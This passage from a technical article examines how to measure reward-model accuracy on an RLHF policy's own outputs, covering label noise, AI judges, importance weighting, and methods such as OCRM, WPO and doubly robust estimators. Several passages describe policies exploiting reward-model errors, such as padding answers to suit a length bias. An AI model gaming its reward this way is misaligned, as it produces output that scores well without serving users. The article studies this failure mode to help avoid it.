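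Suppose $a$ stays at 80%. If the labels are 95% reliable, measured accuracy is 77%. If reliability falls to 70% because the pairs have become closer, measured accuracy falls to 62%.

To tell whether a drop in measured accuracy comes from the reward model or from less reliable labels, a developer can have two people label the same pairs independently. If each labeller is correct with probability $q$, they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is about 90% when $q$ is 95% but only 58% when $q$ is 70%. A real decline in the reward model's accuracy leaves agreement unchanged. For example, when labels are 95% reliable, a reward model that ranks 63% of pairs correctly has a measured accuracy of 62%, but the labellers still agree about 90% of the time.

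A second check is to take the majority of three labels. Measured accuracy would rise from 62% to 67% if noisy labels caused the fall, but only to 63% if the reward model is really worse.

These calculations assume that every pair is equally hard to label. In practice, people and reward models often make mistakes on the same pairs, so the corrected figures are rough, but they still help show how much label noise could matter. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If the two groups were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, each would label about 75% of pairs correctly, and even a perfect reward model would have a measured accuracy of only about 75%.

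Label noise also makes real changes in accuracy look smaller. At 70% reliability, a true fall of 10 points appears as a fall of 4. Nie and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested reward models on pairs that three people had labelled. When scored against one randomly chosen label per pair, a model trained on unanimous labels and a baseline without that training both reached 59.0%. On the pairs where all three labellers agreed, the trained model scored 70.9% and the baseline 66.8%. These are probably the easier pairs, though, so accuracy on them does not estimate accuracy on everything the policy writes.

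### Taking the measurement

A developer can measure on-policy accuracy in five steps:

1. Save a checkpoint of the policy and draw prompts at random from those used in training.
2. Have the checkpoint write two independent responses to each prompt, at the temperature used in training. One pair per prompt is best, because pairs that share a prompt tend to give less information than pairs on different prompts.
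3. Show the pairs in random order to labellers who do not know the reward model's scores. Give at least some pairs to two or three people.
4. Calculate how often the reward model agrees with the labels, and report a confidence interval.
5. Repeat at later checkpoints, with the same instructions and, if possible, the same labellers.

With 500 pairs and an accuracy of 65%, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 4 points, which is enough to distinguish 61% from 81%. Comparing two checkpoints is harder because both figures are uncertain, and a difference of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance. Narrowing the interval for one checkpoint to plus or minus 2 points takes about 2,200 pairs.

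The pairs must be a random sample of the policy's outputs, but common ways of collecting training data don't produce one. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) notes that the original form of RLHF asked people to compare the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. This is a sensible way to choose training data, but accuracy on such pairs would probably be lower than on a random sample. Other teams discard pairs on which people disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends using three annotators per pair and dropping pairs with less than 70% agreement, which leaves only unanimous pairs. Accuracy on these would probably be higher than on a random sample.

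### AI judges and shared errors

Developers can save money by having a language model label the fresh pairs. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, an AI judge costs a tenth as much as human annotators and agrees with people 85% to 90% of the time. Agreement may be lower on pairs of similar quality, which a trained policy is likely to produce more often.

Suppose an AI judge disagrees with the human label on 12% of pairs, and the reward model's accuracy against human labels is 65%. The reward model's measured accuracy will be 77% if the judge agrees with it on all the pairs where the judge and the human disagree, and 53% if the judge agrees with it on none of them. Labelling more pairs with the same judge does not reduce this error.

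The first case, in which the judge shares the reward model's biases, is more dangerous because it makes a bad reward model look good. It is also plausible. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that AI feedback may carry over the judge's biases. If the same judge labelled the reward model's training data, the reward model may have learned those biases, and new labels from that judge won't reveal them. For example, if both prefer long answers, the policy can learn to pad its answers while measured accuracy stays high.

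In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain that open-source groups usually can't afford human feedback during training. Dong and colleagues instead trained a preference model on public datasets and used it to judge new responses. These responses come from the current policy, but the accuracy of the judgments still depends on how well a model trained on old comparisons generalizes to them.

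Human labels on a random subset can correct an accuracy estimate based on an AI judge's labels. The developer measures accuracy on that subset with each set of labels, subtracts the AI-based figure from the human-based one, and adds the difference to the AI-based figure for the full sample. With the 12% disagreement rate above, 300 pairs labeled by both humans and the AI, plus 2,000 labeled only by the AI, give an interval of about plus or minus 4.4 points, compared with 5.4 points for the 300 human labels alone. The interval is only modestly narrower, but the corrected estimate doesn't depend on the judge being unbiased.

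### Collecting comparisons in rounds

Developers usually refresh comparisons in batches, as the summarization project did, sampling each round's new pairs from the updated policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) sets out this procedure formally. The developer can test the old reward model on the new pairs before adding them to its training data. This measures on-policy accuracy with almost no extra work, provided that the developer samples the pairs from the current policy and does not filter them.

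Large laboratories have collected data in rounds for years, though their data rarely meet those conditions. Bai and colleagues updated the models in their labelling interface roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from these models. In the final phase they often had several policies in the interface at once, to compare them and perhaps to make the data more varied.

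Meta also collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* in weekly batches. The team gathered new data with the latest models before each round of tuning because reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on unfamiliar outputs. It held out 1,000 examples from every batch for testing. But the published accuracies combine these test sets, so they do not show how well an older reward model did on a newer policy's outputs.

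Nie and colleagues publish results by batch. They tested four reward models, each trained on all the data available up to a certain date in 2024. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly when annotators judged responses to existing conversations.

| Newest training batch | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
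| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Each reward model did much worse on batches collected after its training data. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, accuracy on later batches was only 50% to 55%. A developer who tested the September model only on September pairs would have greatly overestimated its accuracy in October.

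Changes in the policy probably explain only part of the drop. The September model was no worse on December pairs than on October pairs, even though the chat model had two more months to change. This suggests that the batches also differed in other ways, perhaps in their prompts or in how the team produced the responses. Some responses came from a pool of policies and others from instructions to rewrite an answer, so these figures are not pure on-policy accuracies.

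The December model did well on all four batches, which is evidence against a strong conflict between old and new data. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines almost constant. The reward models in *Llama 2* likewise showed no harm from including older public datasets.

Collecting data in rounds may not be enough to keep a reward model accurate. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that it can reinforce the model's errors, because the policy concentrates on responses that the reward model overrates, and these responses then dominate the next round of training data. In their small-scale experiments, this failure was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent people's true preferences. They propose a penalty that makes policy training account for the policy's effect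 on the reward model's later training.

On-policy accuracy could miss such a failure. If every response has the same overrated feature, the reward model may still rank each pair correctly, because the feature cancels out in the comparison. A developer can check for this by adding pairs that contain one response from the current policy and one from the starting policy. Nie and colleagues had people compare the outputs of consecutive versions before release, and such labels could also test the reward model.

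### Cost, delay and comparability

Measuring a reward model's accuracy takes far less data than training one, which weakens the main practical objection, that fresh labels cost too much. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that large, high-quality preference datasets can be expensive and slow to collect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates $2 to $5 per human comparison. If that price covers all three annotators, testing one checkpoint on 500 pairs costs $1,000 to $2,500. At the same price, the 100,000 to 500,000 training pairs the guide suggests would cost $200,000 to $2.5 million. Testing ten checkpoints would add 5 per cent to the cost of the smaller training set. A large laboratory can afford this, though perhaps a small academic group cannot.

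Delay is a stronger objection. If labels take a week to arrive, the policy may have changed again by then. The developer can still use the result to decide whether to continue from that checkpoint or return to an earlier one. Cheaper signals can show when to buy labels. Before Meta released the twelfth version of its chat model, the new version's responses beat the previous version's on one reward-model measure 70.7% of the time on user traffic, above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic. After release, the new version did no better with users on one measure of engagement and worse on another. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the win rates on user and internal traffic, as a warning.

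Accuracy figures from different teams remain hard to compare, partly because a policy with more varied outputs gives the reward model easier pairs. A team deciding whether to keep training its own policy doesn't need to make that comparison. For those who do, publishing the rate of agreement between labellers would make the comparison easier. Under the simple noise model above, a measured accuracy of 65% means the reward model ranks about 88% of pairs correctly if labels are 70% reliable, but only 67% if they are 95% reliable.

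## The case for correcting old data by reweighting

Supporters of reweighting agree that accuracy should refer to the current policy's outputs, but they doubt that measuring it always takes new labels. A log of 100,000 comparisons probably includes some with responses that the current policy might have written. Giving those comparisons more weight and the rest less makes the log resemble a sample from the current policy. This method, called importance weighting, needs no annotators. It also takes little computing time, because the language models only have to calculate the probabilities of stored responses.

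A developer can use importance weighting on held-out pairs to estimate a finished reward model's on-policy accuracy, or on training pairs to produce a different reward model. The accuracy estimate needs the weights whenever the reward model is better on some pairs than on others. Training may not need them if the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly.

### Weighting the logged pairs

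Let $A(x,y,y')$ be the chance that the reward model's ranking of two responses agrees with a judge's label. On-policy accuracy is the average of $A$ over pairs from the current policy $\pi$. Multiplying and dividing by the logging policy's probabilities turns it into an average over logged pairs:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_\pi(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y,y')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\big[w\,A(x,y,y')\big], \qquad w = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\mu(y'\mid x)}.$$

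The weight of a pair is the product of two ratios, one for each response. If the current policy is three times as likely as the logging policy to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the pair's weight is 1.5. With $z_i = 1$ when the reward model agrees with the label on pair $i$ and $z_i = 0$ otherwise, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_\pi = \frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

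Dividing by the total weight keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. It also introduces a small bias, which disappears as the log grows.

Reweighting requires the probability of each stored response under the model that wrote it, at the original sampling temperature. If this is unavailable, one can fine-tune a language model on the logged responses and use its probabilities instead, but the errors in its log-probabilities add up over a response. If each token's log-probability is off by 0.05 nats in the same direction, the ratio for a 100-token response is off by a factor of about 150.

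The logging policy must also have some chance of producing every response the current policy produces, a condition called overlap. Language models give every possible response a positive probability, so overlap holds formally unless the sampling method excluded unlikely tokens. But if the logging policy had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a response, the log almost certainly doesn't contain it.

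Finally, reweighting assumes that people judge a given pair as they did when the log was made, so the preference probabilities cancel and the formula for $w$ has no term for the labels. If the guidelines have changed, no weighting of responses will correct the labels. A change in prompts is easier to handle in principle, by multiplying $w$ by the ratio of the prompt's current probability to its probability in the log.

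### What the weights cost in precision

In the earlier example of easy, close and new-style pairs, the weight of each kind is its share of current outputs divided by its share of the log. This gives 0.21 for easy pairs, 2.2 for close ones and 6 for those in the new style. The weighted accuracy is

$$0.70\times0.21\times90 + 0.25\times2.2\times65 + 0.05\times6\times40 \approx 61\%,$$

which is the on-policy figure.

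The estimate is less precise than one from an equal number of fresh pairs, because a few logged pairs have most of the influence. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For 1,000 logged pairs in these proportions, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 3,042, so the effective sample size is about 329 (1,000² / 3,042). The 95% interval widens from about ±3 points to about ±5. The 50 pairs in the new style account for 59% of the sum of squares.

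Weighting pairs by broad kind is practical because it doesn't require the logging policy's probabilities. A developer can sample the current policy, measure the share of pairs in each kind, and compare these shares with those in the log. The estimate is right if the reward model is equally accurate on old and new pairs of the same kind. That assumption is doubtful for the new style, because 50 early examples may not resemble what the policy writes once it uses that style regularly.

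### Why weights for whole responses collapse

Weighting by response probabilities doesn't require choosing kinds, but the weights vary far more. The log of a response's ratio is a sum of many small terms, one per token, so a normal distribution is a reasonable first approximation. Suppose its variance over the logged responses is $s^2$. Because the ratios average one, its mean must be $-s^2/2$, and the KL divergence between the current and logging policies is $s^2/2$.

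At 5 nats per response, $s^2$ is 10. A pair has two independent responses, so the variance of its log weight is 20. For log-normal weights with mean one, the average squared weight is the exponential of this variance, so the effective share of the sample is $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion. In general, the effective share is $e^{-4\,\mathrm{KL}}$, and the table shows the results of this formula for a log of 100,000 pairs.

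| KL divergence per response (nats) | Effective share | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 67,000 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 13,500 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1,800 |
| 2 | 0.03% | 34 |
| 5 | 0.0000002% | 0.0002 |

At 5 nats, a typical logged pair has a weight of about 0.00005. The weights average one only because a few rare pairs have very large weights. A pair typical of the current policy has a weight of about 22,000, and only about four logged pairs in a million have a weight at least that large. A log of 100,000 pairs would probably have none, so the estimate would depend on the few pairs with the largest weights.

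The measured effective sample size gives only a partial warning. Its formula can never give a value below one, and the measured value tends to be too high when the log lacks the rare pairs that would have received most of the weight.

Real weights need not be log-normal. Best-of-16, for instance, makes a response at most 16 times as probable, so its weights are bounded. Even so, if the log consists of random samples and the current policy's outputs are best-of-16 winners, the effective share is about 1.5%, so 2,000 logged pairs count as about 29.

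Reweighting is therefore most useful when the policy has moved only a short distance. If a developer collected comparisons from a recent checkpoint and the policy has since moved 0.1 nats, the effective sample size is still two thirds of the number of logged comparisons. The final PPO policies in the summarization project had moved so far from their starting point that the effective sample size would be negligible for a log of any realistic size.

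### Correcting the reward model's training

Ackermann and colleagues apply the same pair weights to the Bradley-Terry loss. They call their method Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM).

Their starting point resembles an earlier result by Munos and colleagues. If a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, its best fit depends on which policy wrote the data. Training finds the best fit to pairs from the starting policy, but the policy update needs the best fit to pairs from the current one. Statisticians call the usual fit inconsistent for this purpose because it doesn't converge to the parameters the update needs.

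Minimizing the weighted loss does converge to those parameters. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on how far the fit can fall short with $N$ pairs. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters that minimize the weighted loss on the log, and $\theta^*$ the best parameters for the current policy. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no single loss exceeds $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\tilde\theta) - \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + WC\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}.$$

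Here $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ is the average loss on the current policy's pairs, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well this type of reward model can fit random labels. Both terms shrink as $N$ grows but are proportional to $W$.

Their language-model experiments have 278,496 logged pairs. With that many pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term alone exceeds $C$ once $W$ is above about 194, and the bound then excludes nothing. A typical pair from a policy 5 nats away has a weight of about 22,000. So at realistic distances the bound doesn't guarantee a good weighted fit, though the fit could still be good, since the bound may be loose.

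Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too long, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages:

1. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 samples.
2. Calculate the weight of every logged pair under the new policy.
3. Retrain the reward model on the same log with these weights.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and reset PPO's optimizer and its value network, which predicts the reward.
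5. Return to the first step.

Recalculating the weights and retraining took 52 minutes on eight graphics processors, compared with 169 minutes for a stage of PPO.

In a toy problem with two-dimensional "responses" and a deliberately small reward model, the results matched the theory. The first reward model's accuracy on the policy's samples fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining with unmodified weights restored accuracy near the current policy, and within three stages the policy was close to the best possible.

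### The language-model results

In the language-model experiments, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the labels and judged the final policies. The main test used Pythia 1B, a small language model, and TL;DR, the collection of Reddit posts from the summarization project. Averaged over three random seeds, the gold model preferred the PPO policy's summaries to the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and this rose to 73.6% with three stages of OCRM.

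The method also beat PPO in the other settings. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% on summaries, but only from 66.1% to 69.5% on chat. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the three-stage policy won 70.4% of comparisons, compared with 57.0% for PPO. The procedure as a whole improves these policies, but it changes several things besides the weights. Ackermann and colleagues separated the effects of some of these changes in single-seed runs.

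| Run | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with the resets | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points between PPO and the best run. This step gives the policy more room to move away from its starting point and leaves the reward model unchanged. ProRL, a concurrent method, uses the same step without any reweighting. A weaker KL penalty throughout training also improved PPO, but not as much as the full method.

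Better reward models contributed at most the other 4.2 points in this comparison. If the new-reference run is comparable to the two-stage run, they contributed at most 1.1 points. Win rates in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.9 points across seeds, so a difference of this size between single runs could be due to chance.

### Nearly uniform weights

Raw weights are too variable to train on, so Ackermann and colleagues flatten them in two ways. They replace the ratio $w$ with a relative ratio, which can't exceed 10, and raise the result to a small power. According to their appendix, the weight in the language-model runs is

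$$\tilde w = \left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}.$$

A pair that is 22,000 times less probable under the current policy than under the starting one has a weight of 0.990. A pair that is equally probable under both has a weight of 1, and one that is 22,000 times more probable has a weight of 1.002. A pair would have to be about $e^{693}$ times less probable to have a weight as low as one half.

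Only differences between weights can affect training, because multiplying every loss by the same number leaves the best fit unchanged. Under the log-normal approximation, the weights for a policy 5 nats from the start would have a standard deviation of about 0.4%. At 40 nats it would be about 1.3%. The effective sample size at 5 nats is only about six pairs below the full 278,496. The weights are therefore almost equal, and the second reward model must be very close to one trained on the log without weights.

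Ackermann and colleagues suggest that, for chat responses of 106 tokens, a power of 0.001 is roughly equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios. But a geometric mean over 106 tokens would need a power of about 0.009, and one over the 212 tokens of a pair would need about 0.005. Their power is five to nine times smaller, so their weights are flatter than a geometric mean would make them.

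The paper's own sensitivity test also suggests that reweighting is not the source of the gain. With two stages, a power of 0.001 gave a win rate of 74.3% without the relative ratio and 74.4% with it. Powers of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The win rate shows no trend across these powers, but if reweighting were the source of the gain, making it 30 times stronger should have visibly raised or lowered the win rate.

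So reweighting probably accounts for very little of the gain. The retraining itself is a more likely source of whatever gain the new KL reference doesn't explain. Two reward models trained separately on the same data usually make somewhat different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes may lose that advantage under the second. A run that retrains the reward model with every weight set to 1 would settle the question, but the published ablations don't include one. Measuring each reward model's accuracy on the current policy's outputs would also help, and the gold model could easily label those outputs. For the language models, Ackermann and colleagues report win rates and gold scores instead.

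Retraining more often did not help either. Stages of 25,000 or 50,000 samples gave worse policies than stages of 100,000, even though the reward model never got as far out of date. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the value network is inaccurate for a while after each reset. That is plausible, but it means the experiment can't show that keeping the reward model current helps.

### Weighting by the current policy's probability

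The ratio can't be calculated for many public datasets. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which drops the logging policy from the formula. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the current policy's probabilities of the two responses.

They justify this by imagining endless pairs sampled from the current policy, keeping only those already labeled in the dataset. Each stored pair would then appear in proportion to its probability under the current policy. The argument is correct for a fixed list of pairs, but the list reflects the logging policy. If a log has nine formal answers for every casual one, and the current policy is equally likely to write any of them, these weights give formal answers nine times the influence. Dividing the weights by the logging probabilities would correct that. As Ackermann and colleagues point out, the method corrects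 the data exactly only if the logging policy chose uniformly among responses.

Probabilities of whole responses also vary too much to use directly. If each token of a 100-token response has probability 0.8, the response has probability $2\times10^{-10}$. If each token has probability 0.6, the response has probability $7\times10^{-23}$, about three trillion times smaller. WPO therefore uses the geometric mean over tokens, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.6. This makes training stable and removes the bias towards short responses, but the weighted average no longer estimates anything on the current policy's distribution.

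WPO also adjusts for prompts on which even the policy's own outputs have low token probabilities. It divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point, so responses typical of the current policy have weights near 1.

On AlpacaEval 2, an automated chat test that adjusts for length, WPO raised a Mistral model's average win rate over five seeds from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4%, and a Llama 3 model's from 28.2% to 33.8%. Scores on a second chat test, MT-Bench, barely changed. Fresh outputs improved win rates more than the weights did. When Zhou and colleagues added the policy's own outputs to the data, plain DPO reached 37.9% with Mistral and 44.2% with Llama 3, although the two datasets may differ in other ways.

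Other researchers have had mixed results with WPO. In Ackermann and colleagues' table, it does better than DPO in three of six settings and worse in the other three, although they describe it as a consistent improvement. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also applies importance sampling to DPO and similar methods, whose policies can also deteriorate during training.

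All of this work applies its corrections to training. WPO's weights can't replace the ratios in an accuracy estimate, because the result would be neither offline nor on-policy accuracy. The weights could still help a developer find the logged pairs most like the current policy's outputs and inspect the reward model's errors on them.

### New responses with guessed labels

Reward Learning on Policy (RLP), a method by Lang, Huang and Li (2024), retrains the reward model on new responses without collecting human labels for them, whereas importance weighting uses old responses that have real labels. One version of RLP uses the new responses only to improve the reward model's internal representations, and the other generates synthetic preference labels.

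Ackermann and colleagues rebuilt the version with invented labels. For each prompt, the policy writes ten responses, and a separate model groups the responses that imply one another. If the largest group has at least four members, the program marks one as preferred and takes the rejected response from another group.

The labels depend on the assumption that the most common answer is the best. This is reasonable for factual questions, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. It is riskier after a policy has drifted, because most of its responses may share an overrated trait, which the new labels would then reinforce. Grouping answers by meaning also can't separate two that differ only in style.

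The rebuilt RLP did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings. With Pythia 1B on TL;DR it reached 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for PPO, and varied by 9.7 points across seeds. The rebuild and a shorter training run may explain some of the shortfall, so these results are weak evidence against the original RLP.

### Combining a preference model with the weights

The direct method, an alternative to reweighting old pairs, trains a model to predict how people would judge a pair and applies it to unlabelled outputs from the current policy. It avoids extreme weights, but its estimates are biased if the model's predictions are. Doubly robust estimators combine this method with reweighting.

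*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) tested the direct method, weighting, and doubly robust estimators, which combine the two. The goal was to estimate how good a policy is, defined as the chance that people prefer the response it puts first. In simulations with a correct preference model, a doubly robust estimator was the most accurate. When errors were added to the preference model, the direct method became less accurate than weighting, and the doubly robust estimators lost less accuracy.

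They also reduced the variance of the weights by ignoring the order in which a policy lists its responses, since people's preferences don't depend on it. In a test on 500 real prompts, this version performed best on lists of three or more responses. The direct method did well on pairs because people's preferences between the two best responses were close to even, so a constant guess of 50% was nearly right.

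Each prompt in that test had only seven possible responses, and the researchers rescaled the policies' probabilities to cover only those seven. This keeps the ratios moderate, so the test doesn't show that weighting would work for a policy that can write any response.

The same construction gives an estimate of reward-model accuracy. Let $\hat A(x,y,y')$ be a preference model's prediction of how often people would agree with the reward model's ranking of a pair. With $M$ fresh, unlabelled pairs from the current policy and $n$ logged pairs,

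$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat A(x_j,y_j,y'_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(z_i - \hat A(x_i,y_i,y'_i)\big).$$

The first sum is the predicted accuracy on current outputs. The second uses real labels to measure the prediction's error on logged pairs, weighted to resemble current ones. Suppose the preference model predicts 70% on current outputs. On the weighted log it predicts 72%, but the labels give 63%, so the prediction is 9 points too high. The estimate is $70 - 9 = 61\%$. This is the correction described earlier for AI judges, but with weights added and old human labels in place of new ones.

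The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the preference model or the weights are right. If the preference model is right, the errors in the second sum average to zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the second sum removes the preference model's bias. When both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. For example, if the weights are typically off by 20% and the predictions by 10 percentage points, the bias is at most about 2 points.

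The preference model should not be the reward model under test. A reward model used to predict how often people agree with its own rankings will always predict at least 50%, and a badly overconfident one would predict nearly 100%. The correction would then depend entirely on the weights.

In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give a version for comparing a policy with the one that generated the log. They tested the double protection on generated film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences and the true value was known to be 0.681. They spoiled the preference model by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the weights by using the wrong model for the logging probabilities. With both spoiled, the error was large and hardly fell after 800 comparisons. It was much smaller with either one intact, and close to zero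 at 1,500 comparisons with both intact.

Xu and colleagues also trained policies with this estimator. On TL;DR, where the available reference model did not match the data, GPT-4o preferred their policy to those from seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5%. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, the version with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat PPO 57% of the time and roughly tied with DPO. These comparisons show that the method can train good policies, but they don't test its estimates of accuracy.

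Their theory assumes that the ratios have an upper limit, and their program cuts off the largest ones to keep training stable. Their comparison is easier to estimate than on-policy accuracy because one response in each pair still comes from the logging policy, so the weight contains only one ratio. At 5 nats, the log-normal calculation gives an effective share of $e^{-10}$, or about 5 logged responses in 100,000, while the share for accuracy on pairs from the current policy is still $e^{-20}$.

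A good preference model shrinks the errors that the weights multiply, but it can't supply the missing pairs. When the two policies are this far apart, the second sum is either close to zero or dominated by a few comparisons, and the estimate is only as reliable as the preference model. To check that model, a developer would have to label some of the current policy's outputs. Those pairs need no weights because they come from the policy being studied.

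## The case that accuracy is the wrong quantity

Some researchers argue that on-policy accuracy would be a poor guide to the policy that training produces, even if a developer could measure it exactly, at every checkpoint and without label noise. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores, which also affects the policy update. It also counts every ranking error equally, although some errors change what the policy learns and others hardly do.

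In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen and colleagues optimized Llama 3 8B Instruct against various reward models, using best-of-N and PPO. They compared each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench with the resulting policy's regret, meaning the true reward lost by optimizing the reward model instead of the true reward. Accuracy was related to regret, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret. The relationship was generally stronger for best-of-N than for PPO, which fits the weak link between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results.

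### Score gaps and the speed of learning

Razin and colleagues offer one explanation. They study reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores differ across the responses that the policy writes to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

The policy gradient is an average over the same pairs, as the case for fresh comparisons showed. It multiplies each score difference by the difference between two directions, $s(y)-s(y')$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the gradient:

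$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]\big\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\|s(y)\|^2}.$$

If everything the policy is likely to write gets nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero, even if the tiny differences rank the responses perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that a gradient this small can't grow quickly once training starts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to gains in the true reward as well as in the reward model's score.

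For example, suppose a policy writes a good, fair or poor response to a prompt, each a third of the time, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Suppose also that training can adjust the probability of each response separately. The last column shows how fast the true reward changes when training begins.

| Reward model | Scores (good, fair, poor) | Accuracy | Reward variance | Initial change in true reward |
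|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order, small gaps | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 100% | 0.0067 | +0.022 |
| One error, large gaps | 1, −1, 0 | 67% | 0.67 | +0.111 |
| Two errors, large gaps | −1, 1, 0 | 33% | 0.67 | −0.111 |

The reward model with one error improves the policy five times as fast as the perfect one. High variance alone does not help, because the model with two errors has the same variance but makes the policy worse.

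With a KL penalty, longer training would not close the gap in this example. When $\beta = 0.1$, the formula behind DPO shows that training against the perfectly accurate model can at best produce a policy that writes the good response 67% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for the model with one error.

Multiplying the first model's scores by ten would make them equal the true rewards and solve the problem here. But a single multiplier doesn't help when the gaps are tiny on some prompts and large on others. It also amplifies the noise in gradients that the training algorithm estimates from a few samples. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends.

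They also prove that a reward model's accuracy does not determine how quickly it raises the true reward. For any starting policy, they construct a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a chosen amount, and a fast one that ranks almost every pair wrongly because it gives one good response a high score and all the others scores near zero. These constructions show only what is possible, since at almost any level of accuracy some reward models work quickly and others slowly. For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order of the scores decides which response is chosen.

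The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose responses A and B are equally good, but one reward model gives a high score only to A and another only to B. A policy that almost never writes B gets nearly identical scores from the second model for everything it writes, so it learns very slowly. A policy that almost never writes A learns very slowly from the first model for the same reason, so no ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can be right for both policies.

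The constructions assume exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response. In a real language model, raising the probability of one response also changes the probability of similar ones. The result on minimum training time also assumes exact gradients, but it applies to ordinary language models.

### An experiment with both accuracies

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, using a public reward model called ArmoRM in place of the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. Some prompts had pairs sampled from the starting policy, the rest had stored pairs from UltraFeedback, and ArmoRM labelled both. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept the order of the responses but nearly eliminated the gaps between their scores on those prompts.

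| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Offline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Stored pairs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

On-policy accuracy here is measured on responses from the starting policy, before any reinforcement learning. Offline and on-policy accuracy rank the trained models in nearly opposite orders. The model trained only on stored pairs has the highest offline accuracy of the five and the lowest on-policy accuracy. A developer who looked only at offline accuracy would choose the model that is worst at judging the policy's own responses.

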